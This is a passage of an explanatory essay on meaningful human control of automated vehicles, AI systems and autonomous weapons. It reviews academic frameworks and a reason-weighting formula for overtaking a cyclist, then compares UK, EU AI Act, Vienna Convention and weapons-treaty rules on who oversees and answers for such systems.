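The method gives designers and regulators a planned way to change the goal, which the feedback loop in a cruise control lacks. But Calvert is too optimistic about learning from experience. He expects users to get better at exercising control as they gain experience, whereas the Tesla drivers whom Suryana and colleagues studied became less ready to intervene as their confidence grew. Software that learns on the road raises a different problem, because a car may behave differently months after a regulator approved it. These changes can weaken tracing unless someone tests them.

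Calvert's 2025 framework applies the same approach to any autonomous system. He derived nine principles from publications on weapons, driving and healthcare, and from related ideas such as certification. In summary, they ask designers to:

1. distinguish people close to the system's operation from those further away, such as regulators;
2. satisfy the tracing condition;
3. satisfy the tracking condition, and let people challenge the system's performance;
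4. consider the whole system, including how its parts affect each other;
5. use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate existing ones;
6. provide for both kinds of updating;
7. involve a broad range of affected people;
8. make clear how the person and the machine share control;
9. include backups in case something fails.

Backups are new to the theory, and Calvert suggests that a user or a remote supervisor could serve as a backup. In his example of software that diagnoses patients, the hospital first has to establish whether the physician, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible for a diagnosis. A physician then approves each diagnosis before treatment, and the software alerts the physician when its confidence is low. Physicians, regulators and patient groups help refine the arrangement.

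The principles help people notice that someone is missing from a design, but they don't cover how much influence each person should have. Two hospitals could follow all nine and still disagree about when a physician may overrule the software. The approving physician could also end up accepting whatever the software recommends, as the mammography experiment suggests. Calvert collected no data for the framework, and he presents it as guidance that users should not follow blindly.

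### Four properties

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, offer a shorter list. Researchers in engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design brainstormed solutions that would satisfy tracking and tracing, and grouped their ideas into four properties:

- The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and the AI stays within it.
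- The people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect the AI's actions with the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The domain in the first property extends the operational design domain, which carmakers already use to specify the conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which a driving system can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which it ought to work. They compare this with a hammer, which can injure a person but ought to be used for nails. A delivery robot, for example, may be able to drive through a funeral procession, but its designers would have to decide in advance that it should not.

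In one of their scenarios, a company selects job applicants by video. Software compares applicants' words, voices and facial expressions with those of current employees, and the company sets the pass mark for the next round. Neither the company nor the applicants receive an explanation. This arrangement is weak on the third property because the employer has the authority to change the pass mark or abandon the software, but little ability to notice that a good applicant has been rejected unfairly.

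The cascade also does not measure authority. An engineer may fully understand a fault in a car and feel responsible for it, while a manager refuses to release the repair. The engineer would score 5 on both kinds of understanding, even though nobody with that understanding can change the car.

The properties are easier to use as questions than as measurements. Designers can write down a moral domain and check whether the machine stays inside it, but they have no similar test of whether the domain's boundaries are right.

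### Letting a car choose by people's reasons

Suryana's (2026) dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, comes closest to building human reasons into the car itself. Suryana first interviewed experts on automated vehicles to find out which reasons matter in ordinary but ethically ambiguous traffic situations. Several reasons often applied at once, from general norms to the details of operating the car, and their importance depended on the context. His main example is a car about to overtake a cyclist.

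Suryana then put the reasons into a form a computer can use and added a supervisory layer to the car's existing planning and control software. The layer evaluates possible paths against each reason, combines the results for the different people, takes account of the balance between them and selects a path. Engineers do not have to design a new controller, and they can look up how the layer evaluated each path.

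A simplified formula with invented numbers (not Suryana's) illustrates this kind of choice. Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid white line. The car can cross the line to overtake with plenty of room, or wait. Each option receives a score between 0 and 1 for how well it serves each person or organization.

| Whose reason | Overtake | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger: arriving on time | 0.9 | 0.4 |
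| Cyclist: riding without a car close behind | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Road authority: lawful, smooth traffic | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.60 |

If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the three scores for an option, its total score *S* is

*S* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ − *λ* × (highest *r* − lowest *r*)

The weights *w* add up to 1 and set how much each party counts. The last term penalises an option that serves one party much better than another, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. With equal weights and no penalty, the car overtakes, because overtaking scores 0.63 and waiting scores 0.60. With *λ* = 0.5, the car waits, because the score for overtaking drops to 0.28 and the score for waiting drops only to 0.35. Even with no penalty, the car waits if the road authority's weight rises from 33 to 37 per cent and the other two parties share the rest equally.

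The calculation can track a change in someone's reasons. If the passenger's appointment is cancelled, both options may serve the passenger equally well, at 0.6 each. With equal weights and no penalty, waiting scores higher, at 0.67 to 0.53. But the car tracks only the reasons its designers included. If the cyclist is a child having a lesson, and the parent riding behind wants cars to stay well back, changing the weights will not add the parent's wish to the calculation.

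Suryana also studied whether researchers can measure meaningful human control in people who use such cars. In driving simulator experiments, recorded behaviour captured some aspects of tracking during particular encounters but was not enough to establish tracing. This is unsurprising, since a recording may show that a driver braked but not whether the driver understood the car. Assessors who want to score people's understanding will therefore have to question or test them.

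In one of the propositions that accompany the dissertation, Suryana maintains that operators will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, manufacturers will struggle to make drivers feel safe while keeping them feeling responsible. That would be a reason to give more of the responsibility to people outside the car.

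### Who sets the weights

Someone has to choose the numbers in any such formula, and even equal weights are a choice. A manufacturer could choose them, but it has an interest in satisfying its passengers. Passengers could choose them, but cyclists would then have no influence over the cars that overtake them. Experts on automated vehicles can identify reasons that others might miss, but they have no special authority to decide how much a cyclist's peace of mind should count.

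Researchers also cannot simply infer the weights from people's behaviour. In preliminary work by the Delft group, drivers' intentions did not always match their behaviour. A driver may want to give cyclists plenty of room and still pass too close when running late. Santoni de Sio and colleagues ask why automated cars should satisfy the tracking condition if human drivers do not. A plausible answer is that a mistake in a company's software is repeated in thousands of cars, and the company has time to think about such mistakes beforehand.

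Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave the choice of people and reasons mostly to society, and say that nobody should standardise it once and for all. Under Calvert's principles, affected people should also take part in design and evaluation. Both answers are reasonable, but neither includes a method for a city council to follow when cyclists and passengers propose different weights.

### Does a score bring back narrow control?

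The formula resembles the feedback loop that the wider conception was meant to go beyond. The car takes its weights from outside, as a cruise control takes its set-point, so society's reasons would be one more set-point. If the weights undervalue cyclists, the car can choose the highest-scoring path every time and still treat cyclists badly.

Turning reasons into numbers may also leave out those that are hardest to quantify. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe an earlier model by Calvert and Mecacci, in which an automated car gradually learned to overtake a cyclist. The model included traffic safety and arriving on time, but left out how society's values change and affect what risks people accept, because describing this mathematically would have been a massive undertaking. The omission was sensible for a demonstration, but the influence of society is what distinguishes the wider conception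 of control from the narrow one.

Suryana's findings suggest a partial reply to the objection. He argues that reasons do not work as fixed values or as separate costs in a calculation, because how they bear on the right behaviour depends on the situation. A car could therefore give more weight to the cyclist on a narrow road and to the passenger on the way to a hospital. This is much better than a fixed set-point, but someone still has to decide in advance how the weights should vary.

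Other members of the group make only limited claims for quantitative measures. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that ideas such as responsibility will always have a qualitative element, and they describe the cascade as a compressed concept that its users can refine. Another of Suryana's propositions is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control." He regards such control as a principle to guide design rather than a final state that a system reaches.

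The best reply is that narrow control inside the car is compatible with socially embedded control of its goals, because those goals can be updated. The objection is correct that the car needs definite goals, as every automatic machine does. But control over the car is wider if cyclists can find out what the weights are and complain about them, and if a public body can then order the manufacturer to change them.

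That reply moves the question from the formula to the institutions around it, which these methods measure least well. The cascade has no question about whether the public had a say over the goals or whether anyone answered objections. A company could get a top score by employing one engineer who understands the car and accepts responsibility, even if it ignores all complaints from cyclists. Calvert's framework includes government and society in a diagram but does not score them. An assessor could add questions, such as how many complaints led to a change and how long each change took. The answers would also need careful interpretation, since a company can make many trivial changes quickly.

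### What the tests can show

The methods have produced different kinds of results, and researchers have applied them to different things.

| Method | Result | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation cascade | Score for tracing | A car that a person or software can drive |
| Calvert's principles | Diagram of who can control and change a system | Healthcare, as an illustration |
| Four properties | Requirements for a design | Invented cases of driving and hiring |
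| Suryana's method | Choice of a path | Overtaking a cyclist |

Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that their project relied mostly on desk research and simulation, with little feedback from real roads. The pandemic also interrupted a planned simulator study with many participants, so two researchers each ran a study with themselves as the only participant. These studies helped the researchers choose useful measurements, such as variations in heart rate, but could not show how drivers in general behave.

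The group has also evaluated cars already in use, in the study of the three crashes and the interviews with Tesla drivers. These evaluations therefore do not show whether engineers who used the methods from the start would build a better car.

The groups that devised and applied these methods also overlap. Calvert helped to develop the cascade and supervised Suryana's dissertation, and Santoni de Sio, who helped to found the theory, sat on the doctoral committee. Such overlap is common in a small field and does not make the results wrong, but people who share a theory may agree on scores that others would dispute.

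Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that this work helped to inform a European Commission expert group, work on United Nations vehicle regulations and Dutch legislation on experiments with self-driving cars. *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, adapts the chapter by Calvert, Johnsen and George for a broader readership and examines how manufacturers, road authorities and regulators can work together. This interest shows that people find the ideas useful, but not that the scores are accurate.

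Researchers could test the cascade fairly simply by asking several assessors from outside the group to score the same ten cars separately. If one gave a car 2 and another gave it 4, a regulator could hardly base a permit on the result. If the assessors agreed, the researchers could check whether cars with higher scores later had fewer crashes, or whether investigators found it easier to establish who was responsible. Santoni de Sio and colleagues list the connection between better responsibility mechanisms and road safety as a subject for further research.

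## Whom the law treats as the controller

Companies and armies already use machines that need rules, so legislators must write laws before there is a reliable way to score human control. These laws show which conception of control institutions have adopted so far. A law can require direct control, by a person who can steer, override or stop the system while it runs, or indirect control, through duties to design, test and approve the system beforehand. Direct control is close to narrow control. Indirect control involves designers and regulators, but it becomes socially embedded control only if affected people also have some say over the goals.

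### From the driver to the driving system

The 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna Conventions on Road Traffic both require every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The same rule covers people who guide animals along a road. Santoni de Sio and colleagues read the two treaties as defining control as one operator's ability to steer a device directly. That definition made sense when every car needed someone to steer it.

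In 2020, eight governments, including those of France, Russia and Sweden, proposed an amendment to the Vienna Convention. They said they wanted greater legal certainty as vehicles became more automated (United Nations, 2020). The amendment, which added Article 34 bis, took effect on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

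Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), the requirement to have a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a car uses an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations and with national law on its operation. Such a system exercises "dynamic control", which means carrying out all the real-time operational and tactical functions needed to move the car, including steering, regulating speed, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. These functions correspond to the two lower levels of Michon's scheme, so the drafters kept a narrow definition of control and allowed a machine to meet it.

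The word "deemed" does not make the software a driver whom a court could fine, and the amendment names nobody to take the driver's place. It also applies only in countries that have the necessary regulations and legislation. Each country therefore has to decide for itself who is legally responsible for the car.

### A company in place of the driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives most of the driver's responsibility to a company. Before a car may drive itself, the government has to authorise it, and a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, has to answer for how it drives. The Act calls this company the "authorised self-driving entity". The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, by the law firm SHMA, describes the company as primarily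 responsible, rather than the user-in-charge.

The user-in-charge still has duties, such as insuring the car, and must take over when the car signals for it. The user becomes responsible for the driving again once a set period has passed after the signal. The length of that period matters a great deal because some drivers are slow to take over.

By late 2026, only part of the Act was in force. The table draws on Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) and Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

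| Part of the Act | Stage |
|---|---|
| Permits for automated taxi and bus services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Ban on advertising a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" without official approval | Applies from 7 January 2027 |
| Statement of safety principles | Draft published in June 2026, consultation open until 9 September |
| Full set of regulations | Planned for late 2027 |

The advertising ban is meant to stop companies from misleading drivers about how closely they have to supervise the car.

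The draft safety principles require authorised cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A minister announced that the Department for Transport will compare the cars' performance with these principles in its monitoring and annual reports (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In Leveson's terms, the state will then have a goal, a way to observe whether companies meet it, and the power to act.

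An operator also needs the consent of the relevant local authorities before it can get a passenger permit. In October 2026, the Transport Committee of the London Assembly, the city's elected scrutiny body, published a report asking what problems London wants the technology to solve. The trade association techUK welcomed the question, but replied that local consent works best when aligned with the national framework. There is a practical case for such alignment, since a company could hardly run a service under different technical rules in every borough. But if a city may refuse only for reasons the national framework already covers, its residents have little say over whether they want the taxis.

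### London's first robotaxis

Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the software company Wayve began London's first paid robotaxi service on 3 September 2026. Transport for London had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, not under the new permits, and no operator in London had yet completed even the first stage of the permit process. A licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software drives.

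The safety driver's presence may make it harder for an injured person to get compensation. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer has to pay when a car driving itself causes an accident, and the victim need not prove negligence. But a car counts as driving itself only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. Anthony Gold Solicitors therefore think that a safety driver who must supervise the car would appear to rule out this liability, although they consider the question unsettled. The victim might then have to prove that the driver had a reasonable chance to intervene, or that the braking system or software was defective.

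### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. Its high-risk category includes software that selects job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

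- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene or stop it safely.

Abbink and colleagues say the draft article mainly aims to give people a "fail-safe" role, in which they prevent harmful mistakes. The adopted list requires much more of the overseer than pressing a button when a light goes on. It covers three of Leveson's conditions, which are having a model of the system, a way to observe it and the power to act.

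Article 26 extends the duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider. An employer could not meet these duties by telling a junior clerk to approve whatever the hiring software recommends.

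Article 27 of the EU AI Act extends furthest beyond the operator, to the people a system may affect. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk system. So must organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They have to identify who may be affected and what harm could result, describe how oversight will work, and plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how to handle complaints. The article does not require them to consult the people affected. An ordinary private employer that uses hiring software does not have to carry out the assessment, although the software could exclude thousands of applicants.

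These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The AI Act also excludes military systems and leaves most rules for cars to the EU's vehicle approval legislation, so Article 14 does not directly cover autonomous weapons or robotaxis.

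### Three roles for the human in war

Lawyers who write about autonomous weapons have asked more explicitly what roles the human should play. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three from legal and moral principles.

| Role | Basis | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe actor | Laws of war, which protect civilians | Prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm |
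| Accountability attractor | International criminal law | Has enough control for a court to convict them fairly if the weapon commits what would be a war crime |
| Moral agency enactor | Human dignity | Makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property |

A person can serve as a fail-safe even if the machine usually performs better, because machines and people make different mistakes. Image recognition software, for example, has taken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A person who is properly involved in the decision might catch such an error.

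The second role is meant to prevent a culpability gap. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and if a weapon misidentified a target, its commander, programmers and testers could all plausibly claim to have had neither. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the proposal that the state should simply pay for all civilian damage, because compensation does not replace punishment. They cite the Nuremberg Tribunal, which held that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

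To work out when a commander is in control, they discuss a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that

1. if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
2. if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The definition resembles Nozick's conditions for knowledge. It makes control depend on what the commander can predict. The Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon, can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to destroy. A commander might launch it when the only radar nearby is in an empty field. If the enemy later moves the radar next to a hospital, the situation no longer resembles the one the commander had in mind.

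Amoroso and Tamburrini object to the Dutch government's position that people can exercise sufficient control while planning an attack. Planning may be enough for a fixed target that the staff have studied, but it is much less useful when targets appear or move after launch. A ban on all autonomy would go too far, because it would cover widely accepted systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. For such systems, a supervisor who can intervene may be enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose requiring a high level of human control by default, with exceptions only where states agree on them for particular weapons and uses.

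A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explain that a state answers for any breach of the laws of war by its agents, while criminal law covers only certain serious violations by individuals. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander who recklessly takes a risk with a weapon commits a war crime. It is also unclear how far the commander alone should answer for duties that many people share, though digital logs may help investigators find out who did what.

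### Judgement or control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles that keep humans responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles apply to a weapon's entire life cycle and require a responsible chain of human command and control. They therefore cover people other than the operator, but they do not specify who has to do what.

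In 2023, the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Its draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise between two views of what people must do. A commander can exercise judgement before launch, but many supporters of control want someone to be able to intervene afterwards.

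The United States has long preferred the term "human judgment", and its military directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Russia maintains that existing law is sufficient and opposes a new binding treaty. In late 2025, both countries voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that called for the experts to complete their work, although a large majority supported it. The experts' draft is not binding.

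### How the three fields compare

| Field | Direct control | Indirect control | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Driver who can steer and brake | Technical regulations, authorisation, monitoring of companies | Driver, or the authorised company once the UK Act fully applies |
| AI systems in the EU | Overseer who can override and stop the system | Design, training, logs, impact assessment | Provider and deployer |
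| Weapons | Commander or operator who can intervene | Testing, legal review, limits set before launch | Individuals for war crimes, states for any breach |

Road law is moving from direct to indirect control, while many governments and lawyers want to keep direct control of weapons. In the United States, for example, a military directive requires engineers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise judgement. The transport department's 2018 guidance on automated vehicles has no similar requirement and treats the safety driver mainly as a temporary precaution during testing.

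Amoroso and Tamburrini's three roles for the human controller help explain the difference between cars and weapons. A driver is mostly a fail-safe actor, and if a machine avoids accidents better than people do, that reason for keeping the driver disappears. A company can take over much of the accountability, because most victims of road accidents need compensation and a safer car more than they need a conviction. Driving also does not normally involve a decision to kill. In war, accountability and the decision to kill would still require a human even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

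### One named person

Lawyers have good reasons to favour a narrow duty on a named person. People need to know in advance what the law demands of them. A court can also check whether a driver was watching the road far more easily than whether a company's safety culture was adequate, and criminal courts need an individual with a guilty mind. When a duty is spread across an organisation, everyone may assume someone else is fulfilling it.

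The main objection is that the named person may be unable to do what the law requires, as the experiments on supervisors suggest. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect this problem to get worse as weapons become faster. Abbink and colleagues argue that legislators cannot declare someone to be in control just to have someone to hold accountable, and that the person must be in control by some independent standard. A narrow duty can also draw attention away from others, as the Uber case suggests.

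However, the named person does not have to be the operator. The UK Act places a definite duty on a company that can change the software, and the AI Act requires deployers to give their overseers authority and training. Such duties are almost as easy to check as a driver's, and they fall on organisations that can fulfil them. But these duties cannot replace individual guilt where a crime requires it, and a large company may treat fines as an ordinary expense.

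### What a legal text cannot show

A law shows what control lawmakers wanted, but not whether anyone exercises it. The 1968 convention required every driver to be in control at all times, but drivers still fall asleep at the wheel. An employer could comply with the AI Act on paper by training an overseer and giving them a stop button. An inspector would still have to find out how often the overseer disagrees with the software and whether they are right when they do. Those findings would be hard to interpret, since an overseer who never intervenes may be inattentive or may have an excellent system.

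The same is true of duties on companies and regulators. In June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,900 cars because a software fault could let them enter closed construction zones on motorways. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that in November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's cars from the state's motorways. The recall evidently had not solved the problem. In 2023, the department had suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits, but this time it used a narrower power that let the taxis keep running on city streets.
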